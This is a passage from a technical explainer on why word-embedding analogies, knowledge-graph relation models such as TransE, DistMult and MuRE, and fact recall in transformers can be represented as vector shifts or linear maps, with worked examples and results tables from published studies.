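Three coordinates do not reproduce M exactly, though. The dot product of "man" and "king" is 1 − 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.61, but the table has 0.45. The missing part is a fourth pattern, the product of the two attributes, which is +1 for "man" and "queen" and −1 for "woman" and "king". Its coordinate is ±√(s₁s₂) = ±0.4. For "man" and "king", it adds 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16 to the dot product, which gives 0.45.

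With this coordinate added, the four words no longer form a parallelogram. Its value is −0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −1.2 for king − man + woman, but 0.4 for "queen". The prediction therefore misses "queen" by 1.6, and the closest of the four words is now "king", at a distance of 1.28.

The miss, 4√(s₁s₂) in general, is the size of the interaction between royalty and gender, the joint effect that their separate effects don't account for. Raw co-occurrence ratios contain this interaction because they are products. The PMI embedding of the same four words has no fourth coordinate for the interaction, only three coordinates: ±0.87 for royalty, ±0.51 for gender, and a constant that cancels in every offset.

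In a larger vocabulary, the error in analogies depends on how many coordinates the embedding has. With eight attributes, M has 8 patterns for single attributes, 28 for products of two, 56 for products of three, and so on. If the strengths are small and similar, the single attributes have the largest weights after the constant, so an embedding with nine coordinates contains the constant and the eight single attributes but no products, and analogies are almost exact. But if three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product of the two strong ones (0.72) outweighs the weak one, so the embedding includes that product before the weak attribute.

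An inexact parallelogram can still give the right answer if all other words are farther from the prediction. In simulations with eight attributes of nearly equal strength, Korchinski and colleagues obtained perfect accuracy from M at dimensions that included all products of a given number of attributes. When the strengths varied widely, M typically never reached perfect accuracy. The logarithm of M reached perfect accuracy with eight coordinates, whatever the strengths.

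### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues then built embeddings from real co-occurrences in Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and tested them on the Google set of analogy questions. They added 0.01 to M before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm is undefined for pairs that never occur together. Log M gave higher accuracy than M, and its accuracy levelled off as they added coordinates. Under their scoring formula, an answer is correct only if it is the closest word in the whole vocabulary, including the question words.

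The comparison is consistent with the attribute model, but logarithms could also help simply because they reduce the influence of extreme ratios, whether or not attributes act independently. A PMI of 7 corresponds to a ratio of about 1,100, and a few rare pairs with ratios that large can dominate a fit to M.

In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos tested the model more specifically and found that analogies persist in embeddings trained without the word pairs that exemplify them. Even with every co-occurrence of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and "actor" with "actress" removed, king − queen + woman still leads to "man".

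In the attribute model, this follows from the number of words. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and removing the gender pairs changes only one of the 256 entries in each word's row. The weight of the gender pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, 256, while the total change is only about √256 = 16, so the pattern hardly changes. The position of "queen" depends on its co-occurrence with all words that have a gender, and "king" is only one of them.

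In Wikipedia data, Korchinski and colleagues removed the pairs of each relation in turn, and accuracy barely fell. They also tried removing the pairs of all relations at once. In the simulations, the gaps left by the removed pairs acted as noise, adding weak patterns that eventually broke the analogies in embeddings with many coordinates.

Real vocabularies lack most combinations of attributes, so the researchers tested whether the model needs them all. They simulated 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and varied the co-occurrences randomly by about 10%. Accuracy remained excellent with 12 or more coordinates.

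The independence of attributes is an idealisation. If royalty changed how strongly gender affects a word's neighbours, log M would contain an interaction and the parallelogram would no longer be exact. In real embeddings, the offsets for the same inflection are about 73° apart on average, whereas in the noiseless model they are parallel. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model also leaves out the multiple meanings of words such as "bank" and the hierarchies that some attributes form. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to one kind of hierarchy, the relation between a general term and a more specific one.

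The model also assumes that each attribute takes one of a few discrete values. Karkada and colleagues studied continuous attributes, such as the time of year. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, which places the months on a circle in the embedding. The step from January to February therefore points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. No single offset can represent "next month", even though the relation is regular and the embedding comes from the same kind of statistics.

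### Earlier explanations

Three earlier accounts also connect analogies to PMI, but they make different assumptions. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) model how text is generated. A vector c, representing the current topic, moves slowly and at random. At each step, a word w is added to the text with probability proportional to exp(c·v), where v is the vector of w. They assume that word vectors are *isotropic*, meaning spread evenly in all directions.

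Under these assumptions, one can average over all topics. The probability of a word with vector v is then about exp(|v|²/2d)/Z, where |v| is the length of v, d the number of coordinates and Z a constant. The probability that two words with vectors v and u occur together is about exp(|v + u|²/2d)/Z². Dividing this by the two single probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

PMI ≈ (|v + u|² − |v|² − |u|²)/2d = v·u/d.

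This result covers short embeddings, but it is only approximate. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to real PMI values, the average error was 17%, larger than the typical gap between the best answer to an analogy question and the second best. They explain that analogies still work because a single offset must fit the log-ratios for the entire vocabulary at once, so most errors average out. This multiplies the relative error by √(d/n), where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of words. With 300 coordinates and their vocabulary of 68,430 words, the error would be about 15 times smaller.

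This second step assumes the ratio condition holds up to noise, so it explains how parallel offsets survive compression but not why the ratios agree. Korchinski and colleagues object to isotropy as well, because perfectly isotropic vectors would give d patterns of equal weight, while the weights in real PMI tables vary widely. They also find it implausible that meanings would spread evenly in a space regardless of how words are related, since the leading patterns of real tables correspond to recognisable attributes.

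Measurements by Arora and colleagues partly support the first objection. In their embeddings, the smallest *singular value*, a measure of how far the vectors spread in a given direction, was 11, while the quadratic mean was 34.3. Squaring these values gives the weakest direction about a tenth of the average weight. However, the averaging argument requires only that no direction be much weaker than the rest, and a ratio of one to three may satisfy this.

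Allen and Hospedales raise a different problem. Arora and colleagues use the same vector for a word as a target and as a neighbour. This is possible only if no pattern in the PMI table has a negative weight, but some patterns in real tables do. Korchinski and colleagues make the same simplification. Even in their four-word example, the constant pattern of log M has a weight of −1.18 with the strengths used above, though this doesn't affect the offsets.

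Allen and Hospedales start from paraphrases and make no assumptions about how word vectors are distributed. "King" paraphrases the pair {man, royal} if the words around "king" are distributed like the words found where "man" and "royal" occur together. The analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen" requires {woman, king} to paraphrase {man, queen}. They prove that the vector for "queen" then equals king − man + woman plus some error terms. One term measures how inexact the paraphrase is, and the others measure how far the words within each pair depend on each other. The shift of −log k in word2vec's dot products cancels because the calculation adds one word and subtracts another.

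The equation holds for any four words because the error terms make up any difference between the two sides. It explains an analogy only if these errors are small or cancel. Allen and Hospedales calculated them for the "queen" example from a small extract of Wikipedia and found that their total was smaller for "queen" than for other candidates. But Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018, later revised) point out in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* that there is no systematic evidence that this explanation works in practice. Fournier and Dunbar reject it in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*.

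Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that the embedding reproduces the PMI table exactly, that a word's target and neighbour vectors differ only by a scale factor shared by all words, and that every word has the same probability of reappearing near itself. The squared distance between two word vectors then depends only on their *shifted PMI*, defined as PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y), and words with a higher shifted PMI are closer together. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have the same length, so all pairs in a relation, such as (man, woman) and (king, queen), must have the same shifted PMI.

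They tested this on the 14 relations of the Google set. Accuracy tended to be lower where the shifted PMI varied more between pairs (correlation −0.70). Common capitals had a variance of 0.35 and an accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 4.01 and 9.2% for currencies. Currency names are also rare, and a typical pair occurred together only 19 times in Wikipedia, so noisy estimates could account for both the high variance and the low accuracy. Across random word pairs, the correlation between distance and shifted PMI was only about 0.5, although it would be perfect if the assumptions held exactly.

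Equal sides don't guarantee a parallelogram, as Allen and Hospedales objected. The revised version adds the condition that all four points lie in one plane, but this is still not enough. For example, the pairs (0, 0) → (3, 1) and (1, 1) → (4, 0) lie in one plane, their offsets have the same length, and their starting points are as far apart as their end points. But the offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which differ because the lines joining each pair cross. Equal shifted PMI is therefore necessary for an exact analogy under these assumptions, but not sufficient.

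Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, with exact factorisation, offsets are equal if and only if the ratio condition holds. This makes the condition precise but doesn't explain where it comes from. Korchinski and colleagues ask how closely the ratios must agree in such accounts, how many coordinates an embedding needs, and whether it learns some analogies before others. In their own model, the ratios agree exactly before noise is added, each attribute needs one coordinate, and an embedding of log M represents the strongest attributes first. These results depend on the assumption that attributes act independently.

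### A non-linear version of word2vec

All these accounts rely on the dot product. Adding an offset r to a word vector changes its dot product with a neighbour vector c by r·c, whatever the word vector is. Equal log-ratios can therefore correspond to equal offsets. If training used a more flexible scoring function, the same offset could change the score by different amounts for different word vectors, and this correspondence would no longer hold.

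Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, tested this by altering a variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. Normally, each coordinate of the context vector contributes to the score in proportion to its value, which corresponds to a straight line through the origin. The researchers allowed this line to have a bend and let the program learn where it lies and how steep the line is on either side. They trained both versions on 17 million words from Wikipedia and measured accuracy on the standard analogy questions:

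| Coordinates | Dot product | Bent lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.38% | 42.96% | 7.42 points |
| 200 | 53.18% | 40.66% | 12.52 points |
| 400 | 50.77% | 32.43% | 18.34 points |

The bent lines double the number of parameters per word, which alone might lead to overfitting. But the non-linear version with 100 coordinates has about as many parameters as the linear one with 200, and still scores about 10 points lower (42.96% against 53.18%). The gap is almost the same between the non-linear version with 200 coordinates and the linear one with 400. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the decline isn't simply due to the number of parameters and that the linear form of the objective supports analogies.

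This is direct evidence that the training objective matters, because both versions learned from the same text. It doesn't establish that the loss of parallel offsets caused the decline. Analogy accuracy also depends on which words lie close together, and a model that fits a small text too closely could produce worse embeddings in general. The researchers measured neither the angles between offsets nor the quality of the embeddings on other tasks. A straight line doesn't seem to be strictly necessary, since the non-linear version still answered between 32% and 43% of the questions correctly, although crowding around the question words may account for some of these answers. The experiment also doesn't show whether the bent lines represent other relations better, such as those that need a relation matrix or involve an interaction, because the questions tested only addition.

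## Knowledge graphs: relations as shifts and relations as matrices

Parallel offsets in word2vec embeddings are a by-product of training, whereas knowledge graph models learn relations directly. These models give each relation its own vector or matrix, and training adjusts the embeddings to fit it. They therefore show how well a shift or a matrix can represent a relation when the embeddings are trained for that purpose.

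### Link prediction

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Ann, parent of, Carol). The subjects and objects are called *entities*. Most knowledge graphs are missing many true facts. *Link prediction* is the task of finding these facts, for example by completing (Ann, parent of, ?) or (?, parent of, Carol).

A model answers by scoring every entity in the graph and ranking the entities by score. During training, it learns to score known triples above false ones, which are usually made by replacing the subject or object with a random entity. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard test. It takes true triples the model has not seen, hides the subject or object, removes all other known correct answers from the ranking, and records the rank of the hidden entity. Researchers then report top-10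 accuracy, the share of hidden entities ranked in the first ten, or mean reciprocal rank, which gives more weight to the top few places.

### Three scoring formulas

Take a family of four. Ann and Bob are married, and Carol and Dan are their children. Suppose that their embeddings are:

| Person | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 1, 1) |
| Bob | (2, −1, 1) |
| Carol | (1, 1, 1) |
| Dan | (1, 1, −1) |

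Let a be the embedding of the subject and b that of the object. TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, represents a relation as a shift r and scores a triple by how close the shifted subject comes to the object:

−|a + r − b|.

DistMult uses a *diagonal* matrix R, which multiplies each coordinate by its own factor and never mixes coordinates. Its score is the dot product of Ra and b:

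Ra·b = r₁a₁b₁ + r₂a₂b₂ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the factors. MuRE, from 2019, combines a diagonal matrix with a shift:

−|Ra + r − b|² + βₐ + β_b.

The numbers βₐ and β_b belong to the two entities and can raise the scores of entities that occur in many facts.

DistMult's score is not quite a test of whether Ra ≈ b, the definition of a relation matrix used so far. Charpenay and Schockaert (2025), in *Less Is MuRE*, relate the two by the identity

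2(Ra·b) = |Ra|² + |b|² − |Ra − b|².

The dot product is therefore high when Ra is close to b, but also when b is long. MuRE measures the distance itself.

### What a shift cannot do

"Married to" is symmetric, since it holds in both directions. Representing it as an exact shift r would require Ann + r = Bob and Bob + r = Ann. Adding the two equations gives 2r = 0, so r = 0 and Ann and Bob have the same embedding. If the equations hold only approximately, the sizes of the two errors still add up to at least twice the distance between Ann and Bob, whatever r is.

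The model can still rank the right answer highly despite this error. With r = 0, the entity closest to Ann ranks first for (Ann, married to, ?). That is always Ann herself, but training can move Bob close enough to rank second. The problem is worse when a graph has several symmetric relations. "Sibling of" also needs r = 0, so the model would give the same answers for Ann's siblings as for her husband.

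The matrix with factors (1, −1, 1) solves the first problem by flipping the sign of the second coordinate, which maps Ann's embedding to Bob's and Bob's to Ann's. The matrix with factors (1, 1, −1) flips the sign of the third coordinate and does the same for Carol and Dan. Marriage and siblinghood now have different representations, and all four people keep separate embeddings.

"Parent of" raises a different difficulty, because Ann has two children, Carol and Dan. Ali and colleagues point out that if Ann + r is close to both children, the children must be close to each other. If their embeddings became identical, every other fact about Carol, including her marriage and her children, would also apply to Dan. Similarly, Ann and Bob must be close to each other if Ann + r and Bob + r are both close to Carol.

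A matrix can remove the second conflict by flattening the space. In MuRE, the factors (½, 0, 0) followed by the shift (0, 1, 0) send both Ann and Bob to (1, 1, 0), although their embeddings differ. This point is at a squared distance of 1 from each child, 2 from Ann and 6 from Bob, so the children rank first. But MuRE still predicts a single point, so it can match two children exactly only if their embeddings are identical. DistMult is less restricted because its dot product ignores any difference between two objects that is perpendicular to Ra. Any number of children can therefore have equally high scores without being close together.

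A shift may still rank candidates correctly in a one-to-many relation. In the example, the average offset from parent to child is (−1, 1, −1), which takes Ann to (1, 2, 0). The squared distance from this point is 2 to each child and 3 to Ann herself, so the children correctly rank ahead of her, though the errors are larger than in MuRE.

### What a diagonal matrix cannot do

Swapping a and b doesn't change DistMult's score, because r₁a₁b₁ = r₁b₁a₁, and likewise for the other terms. In the example, (Ann, parent of, Carol) and (Carol, parent of, Ann) both score 2r₁ + r₂ + r₃, whatever the values of r₁, r₂ and r₃. DistMult therefore can't classify Ann as Carol's parent without also classifying Carol as Ann's parent.

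The limit comes from combining a diagonal matrix with a dot product. A full matrix, as in RESCAL (2011), mixes coordinates and can score the two directions differently. Replacing the dot product with a distance also removes the symmetry, even with a diagonal matrix. With the factors and shift above, MuRE gives (Ann, parent of, Carol) a score of −1 and the reverse −3.25, ignoring the β terms.

How much the symmetry matters depends on the questions. To answer (Marie, born in, ?), the model only has to rank cities above people. It would score (Warsaw, born in, Marie) as high as (Marie, born in, Warsaw), but this is harmless because nobody asks about the reversed triple. This probably helps explain why DistMult did well on FB15K-237, a sample of the knowledge graph Freebase, even though at least 205 of its 237 relations hold in only one direction. The result surprised Ali and colleagues. In a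 family tree, by contrast, both ends of a relation are people, so confusing parents with children would produce wrong answers.

Shifts and diagonal matrices also give the same result whichever of two relations is applied first, so a person's father's mother and mother's father would have the same embedding. Full matrices can distinguish the two, and so can MuRE, since doubling a number and then adding 1 is different from adding 1 and then doubling.

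### The Freebase comparison

*Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2015; first version 2014) introduced DistMult and reported that it reached a top-10 accuracy of 73.2% on Freebase, against 54.7% for TransE. These figures look like strong early evidence for multiplication.

But the two models differed in more than their formulas. To reach 73.2%, the researchers started DistMult from 1,000-number entity vectors that word2vec had already learned from text, and passed the embeddings through a non-linear function. Without either change, and with 100 numbers per entity for both models, DistMult reached 58.5%. The non-linear function raised this to 63.3%, and the word2vec vectors added the remaining 9.9 points. The difference in formulas therefore accounts for only 3.8 of the 18.5 points. Yang and colleagues had already improved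 TransE by more than that, from the published 47.1% to 53.9% on a slightly larger version of the data, mainly, they believe, by using a better optimiser.

The results for each type of relation give better evidence about the geometry. When one subject had many objects, TransE ranked the right object in the top ten in 17.4% of cases and DistMult in 46.7%. When many subjects shared an object, their accuracy was 21.1% and 42.9% at finding the subject, but TransE was slightly better at finding the object (83.2% against 81.0%). TransE does much worse than DistMult where a single shifted point has to match many answers, as expected from the algebra.

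The Freebase sample, FB15K, was also an easier test than it appeared. According to Ali and colleagues, about 81% of its test triples were training triples in reverse. For example, a model might be trained on (Carol, child of, Ann) and tested on (Ann, parent of, Carol). Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen removed these inverse relations to make FB15K-237, and other researchers did the same for WordNet, a database of word meanings, to make WN18RR.

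### Retuned models

Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020), in *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, asked how much of the reported progress came from better training. They trained each model in many different ways on the two harder datasets, varying the size of the embeddings, the measure of error and the choice of false triples. The table compares the first published mean reciprocal ranks with theirs:

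| Model | FB15K-237, first | FB15K-237, retuned | WN18RR, first | WN18RR, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE (shift) | 0.294 | 0.313 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| DistMult (diagonal matrix) | 0.241 | 0.343 | 0.430 | 0.452 |
| RESCAL (full matrix) | 0.270 | 0.357 | 0.420 | 0.467 |

On FB15K-237, TransE scored higher than both matrix models in the first reports but lower after tuning. On WN18RR, the matrix models kept a large lead in mean reciprocal rank, but the retuned models are almost equal in top-10 accuracy, at 52.0% for TransE, 53.1% for DistMult and 51.7% for RESCAL. TransE evidently places the right answer in the top ten about as often as the matrix models do, but ranks it lower within the ten.

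The problem with symmetric relations could explain much of the 0.22 gap in mean reciprocal rank between TransE and DistMult. About 34% of the test triples in WN18RR connect words that WordNet lists as derived from each other, such as "question" and "inquire", and this relation works in both directions. If a shift near zero puts the subject itself first and the right answer second, the reciprocal rank is 0.5 instead of 1. Across 34% of the triples, this would lower the mean by about 0.17.

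Ali and colleagues tuned 21 models. On WN18RR, TransE reached a top-10 accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 52.6% for DistMult, 53.9% for RESCAL and 57.9% for MuRE. TransE did better when trained against all entities as possible wrong answers instead of a random sample, an option Ruffinelli and colleagues didn't use for it. TransE did poorly on Kinships, a small graph of family relations among the Alyawarra people of Australia, and on YAGO3-10, a larger graph of general facts. On YAGO3-10, Ali and colleagues used only random samples to limit computation.

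Charpenay and Schockaert separated the formula from the rest more cleanly. They measured distance in the same way throughout, used 40 numbers per entity, and changed only whether the relation could shift the subject, multiply its coordinates, or do both. The mean reciprocal ranks on three small graphs, averaged over five runs, were:

| Relation | Countries | Kinships | UMLS (medical terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
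| Shift only | 0.853 | 0.151 | 0.660 |
| Diagonal matrix only | 0.825 | 0.621 | 0.846 |
| Both | 0.828 | 0.645 | 0.873 |

Matrices often perform better than shifts on knowledge graphs, and much better on Kinships. This counts against the popular claim in its first sense, where "multiplicative" means a relation matrix. Adding a shift to the matrix improves results only slightly in these tests.

The results are consistent with the algebra. The Countries dataset has just two relations, and the symmetric one, between neighbouring countries, is easy to represent by placing neighbours close together. The Kinships dataset has 26 relations with many symmetries, which shifts can't distinguish.

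Training also affects these results. The shift-only model in the table has one adjustable number per relation that ordinary TransE lacks. The model adds this number to every candidate's score, so it can't change how the candidates rank, and any benefit must come from its effect on learning. On Countries, ordinary TransE scored only 0.367, less than half the shift-only model's score. The extra number hardly helped on Kinships, where ordinary TransE scored 0.089.

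The amount of computation can also determine which model scores higher. ComplEx, a relative of DistMult that uses complex numbers to avoid DistMult's symmetry, scored 0.199 on FB15K-237 when Charpenay and Schockaert compared each true triple with 50 random ones. Earlier researchers had reached 0.35 by using all entities as wrong answers, which takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. MuRE's score rose only from 0.295 to 0.32, so ComplEx overtook MuRE.

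### Which relations need which operation

Word co-occurrence suggests a reason why many relations need both a matrix and a shift. *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* starts from vectors of PMI values and divides relations into three types:

- *Relatedness*: two words share some neighbours, as "milk" and "cheese" share "dairy" and "breakfast". To detect this, a model has to compare the relevant coordinates and ignore the rest. A matrix can set the others to zero, but a shift can't remove anything.
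- *Specialisation*: one word also has neighbours that the other lacks, as "king" does compared with "man". These can be added with a shift.
- *Context shift*: each word has neighbours that the other lacks, so the shift must both add and subtract.

The second and third types include an element of relatedness, so they call for a matrix and a shift, as in MuRE. The researchers tested this on WN18RR with embeddings learned from the graph alone. One of their models was MuRE without its matrix, which leaves a shift and the β terms. The table gives top-10 accuracy for some of the relations:

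| Relation | Type | TransE | MuRE without matrix | DistMult | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived word | Relatedness | 93% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| See also | Relatedness | 59% | 73% | 67% | 73% |
| Instance to class (Leipzig → urban centre) | Specialisation | 22% | 52% | 47% | 54% |
| Word to more general term | Specialisation | 2% | 20% | 19% | 28% |
| Word to topic (quark → physics) | Context shift | 19% | 43% | 42% | 53% |
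| Whole to part (aircraft → cabin) | Context shift | 4% | 31% | 28% | 35% |
| All test triples | | 38% | 52% | 51% | 57% |

MuRE's overall lead, which is largest for specialisations and context shifts, agrees with the prediction. The evidence that shifts are unsuitable for relatedness is weaker. Without its matrix, MuRE does about as well as DistMult on these relations, probably because related words can lie close together and need almost no shift. The learned shifts support this explanation, since their lengths are 0.45 to 0.97 for relatedness and 1.53 to 3.18 for the other types. The relatedness relations are also roughly the symmetric ones, so the experiment can't separate the theory's explanation from the simpler one based on symmetry. On NELL-995, a graph of facts collected from the web, DistMult scored 51%, slightly above the shift model's 48%, and MuRE scored 52%.

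Shifts had a clearer advantage when the models classified each triple as true or false instead of ranking candidates. For wholes and their parts, MuRE without its matrix accepted 24% of the true test triples and DistMult accepted 5%. TuckER, which uses full matrices, accepted 9%, so DistMult's forced symmetry can't fully explain the gap. But MuRE without its matrix also accepted many false triples. From a sample, the researchers estimated that about 31% of its additional positive answers were correct, compared with 73% for the full MuRE.

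### The geometry of the learned vectors

The formula also affects how the entities spread out in space. Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, measured this with *conicity*, the mean cosine similarity between each vector in a set and the set's average vector. A value near 1 means that all the vectors lie in a narrow cone, and a value near 0 means that they point in many directions.

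The researchers trained six models on FB15K. In the three they class as additive, including TransE, the entity vectors had low conicity, meaning they were spread fairly evenly around the origin. In the three multiplicative models, including DistMult and ComplEx, the entity vectors lay in a narrow cone. Training with more false triples narrowed this cone further but hardly changed the additive models.

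Part of this follows from the formulas. Adding the same vector to every entity leaves all offsets unchanged, so TransE's scores don't depend on where the origin is, while dot products do. But the use of matrices alone doesn't distinguish the two classes, because two of the additive models, TransR and STransE, also multiply the entities by matrices before adding the shift. All three additive models measure distances, while the multiplicative models use products of coordinates, and this may be the cause. The additive models' limit on vector length is a less likely cause, because HolE, a multiplicative model, has the same limit and still produces a cone.

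Among multiplicative models trained with the same number of false triples, those with lower conicity tended to predict better, so a narrow cone is not a sign of good embeddings.

### The expressive power of MuRE

Charpenay and Schockaert also studied which facts and rules MuRE can represent in principle. They analysed a version that accepts a triple if, in every coordinate,

u₋ ≤ λy − x ≤ u₊,

where x is the subject's value and y the object's. The relation sets the factor λ and the limits u₋ and u₊. It therefore allows a range of objects for each subject instead of a single point. With suitable embeddings, this version can accept exactly the true triples of any knowledge graph and reject all others.

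It can also represent rules, so that they hold for entities added later. Examples are "if X is the mother of Y, then Y is a child of X" and "if X is the mother of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandmother of Z". For chains like the second, the proof requires all relations in a rule to be different and the entities to stay within a bounded region. Rules for symmetric and inverse relations need no matrix. With λ = 1, for instance, the condition −1 ≤ y − x ≤ 1 is symmetric and still allows x and y to differ. A symmetric relation therefore forces r = 0 and identical embeddings only when the shift must hit an exact point.

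MuRE still has difficulty combining symmetric relations with chains, and it can only approximate transitive relations such as "ancestor of". Charpenay and Schockaert add that the embeddings in their proof for chains depend on very small numbers and would be hard to find by training. In practice, the ranges made predictions worse on WN18RR, where mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.436 to 0.292.

The proof that MuRE can represent any graph also sets no limit on the number of coordinates. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2025) calculated how many a model needs if it scores objects by a dot product, as DistMult and RESCAL do. With one coordinate and three entities, only two of the six possible rankings can occur, because changing the query can only stretch or reverse the same list of scores. To produce every ranking of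 n entities, a model needs at least n − 1 coordinates. FB15K-237 would require more than 14,000, while typical embeddings have a few hundred. Ranking by squared distance is equivalent to ranking by a dot product with one extra coordinate, so models that use shifts need almost as many.

A real graph needs far fewer coordinates than the worst case. If no question has more than c correct answers, 2c + 1 coordinates are enough to separate right answers from wrong ones, according to a result that Badreddine and colleagues build on. For a family tree where nobody has more than ten children, 21 coordinates are enough, however many people the tree contains. But the result assumes that each question's query vector can be set separately. TransE, DistMult and MuRE must calculate each query vector from the subject's embedding and a single set of numbers for the relation.

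## Language models recalling facts: added vectors and linear maps

Knowledge graph models have a built-in formula for relations. A language model learns only to predict the next piece of text, so any added vector or matrix that maps "Poland" to "Warsaw" must have emerged in training, as word2vec's offsets did.

### The running sum in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one, the *hidden state*. The hidden state starts as the token's embedding and then passes through a stack of layers, 24 of them in the model GPT2-Medium. Each layer has two parts:

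- *Attention* brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens.
- The *feed-forward network* works on one position at a time and uses only the hidden state at that position.

Both parts compute a vector and add it to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is the embedding plus everything the layers added. At the last position, the model takes the dot product of this sum with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the largest dot product is the model's top prediction.

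Each layer calculates the vector it adds from the current hidden state, so it could add very different vectors for Poland and China. The relation is additive only if the same vector works for both.

### One added vector for capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found cases where a language model recalls a fact by adding a vector to its hidden state. They gave GPT2-Medium one solved example and a question, such as "What is the capital of Poland?", and applied the model's final scoring step to the hidden state after every layer to see which token would score highest if the model stopped there. "Poland" scored highest from layer 15 to layer 18. The feed-forward network in layer 19 then changed the top token to "Warsaw", which remained highest in all later layers.

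The same sequence, in which the subject rises to the top and the answer then replaces it, appeared in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. It also appeared when the models had to capitalise a word or put a verb into the past tense.

To test whether the vector from layer 19 depends on Poland, Merullo and colleagues inserted it into unrelated text. They wrote strings such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which lead the model to predict "China" and contain nothing about capital cities. They then replaced the outputs of the last few feed-forward networks with the vector recorded from the single Poland example. On average, the correct capital rose from about 10th to about 3rd place among the model's predictions, and it came first for 21.3% of countries. Other vectors, also each taken from a single example, put the right answer first for 53.5% of words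 to be capitalised and 7.8% of verbs.

Adding such a vector v to a hidden state h changes a token's score from h·u to h·u + v·u, where u is the token's output vector. If we ignore any layers in between, the change v·u is the same for every h. Suppose that the scores for a hidden state representing China are 10 for "China", 6 for "Beijing" and 2 for "Warsaw", and that v subtracts 6 from every country and adds 3 to every capital. "Beijing" now leads with 9, ahead of "Warsaw" with 5 and "China" with 4. Because v raises every capital equally, the hidden state must already favour Beijing over Warsaw. One of the model's errors, giving Vienna as the capital of Armenia, fits this account, since Vienna is a capital but the wrong one. A more common failure was that the vector had no real effect, which happened for about 37% of countries.

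In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the added vector worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses. The researchers had chosen the layers by hand for GPT2-Medium, so a better choice of layers might improve these results. They also looked for the switch from subject to answer in six further tasks. They found no sign of it in the three where several subjects can share an answer, such as a person's nationality or a country's official language. Even among one-to-one relations, noun plurals showed it only some of the time.

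The mechanism also seems specific to recalling what a model learned in training. When the answer already appears in the prompt, attention can copy it. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, the largest model, and gave it questions about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise the colour, but by only 17 points when it could copy the colour unchanged.

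### A matrix from the model's derivatives

Adding a fixed vector c is a special case of the map b ≈ Wa + c, which also multiplies a by a relation matrix W. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) used this map to approximate how a model gets from a subject to an answer. Here a is the hidden state at the subject's last token in an early or middle layer, after the preceding layers have added information about the subject. The vector b is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the answer. The model itself computes b from a through a complicated non-linear function, b = F(a).

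They estimated W and c from the model itself:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", preceded by seven solved examples, and record a₁ and b₁ = F(a₁).
2. Calculate how quickly each coordinate of b changes when one coordinate of a changes slightly. The table of these rates is the *Jacobian* J₁.
3. Near a₁, approximate F by its tangent: F(a) ≈ b₁ + J₁(a − a₁) = J₁a + (b₁ − J₁a₁).
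4. Repeat this for eight subjects. The average of the Jacobians is W, and the average of the vectors b₁ − J₁a₁ is c.

For example, F(x) = x² has value 9 and slope 6 at x = 3, so F(x) ≈ 6x − 9 near that point. The approximation gives 9.6 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61, but 21 at x = 5, where the true value is 25. Similarly, a linear approximation taken at Miles Davis may fail for other musicians unless the model's computation is nearly linear across all of them.

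In the four relations the researchers measured in GPT-J, W underestimated the change in output between subjects by a factor of about 2.5 to 4.3. They attribute this to the rescaling of hidden states inside the transformer and correct for it by multiplying W by 2.25.

GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so W has almost 17 million entries, far too many to determine from eight pairs. Computing the entries from the Jacobian requires no fitting, which reduces the risk of overfitting. An ordinary regression on the same eight pairs did worse.

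### Which relations the map reproduces

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model answered correctly. They measured *faithfulness*, the share of new subjects for which the map gives the same first token as the full model. They also used W in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the output b′ for a guitarist and calculated which change to a would turn b into b′. The edit succeeds if the model, running normally from the changed hidden state, answers "guitar". The table gives their results for some of the relations in GPT-J:

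| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 69% | 86% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
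| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
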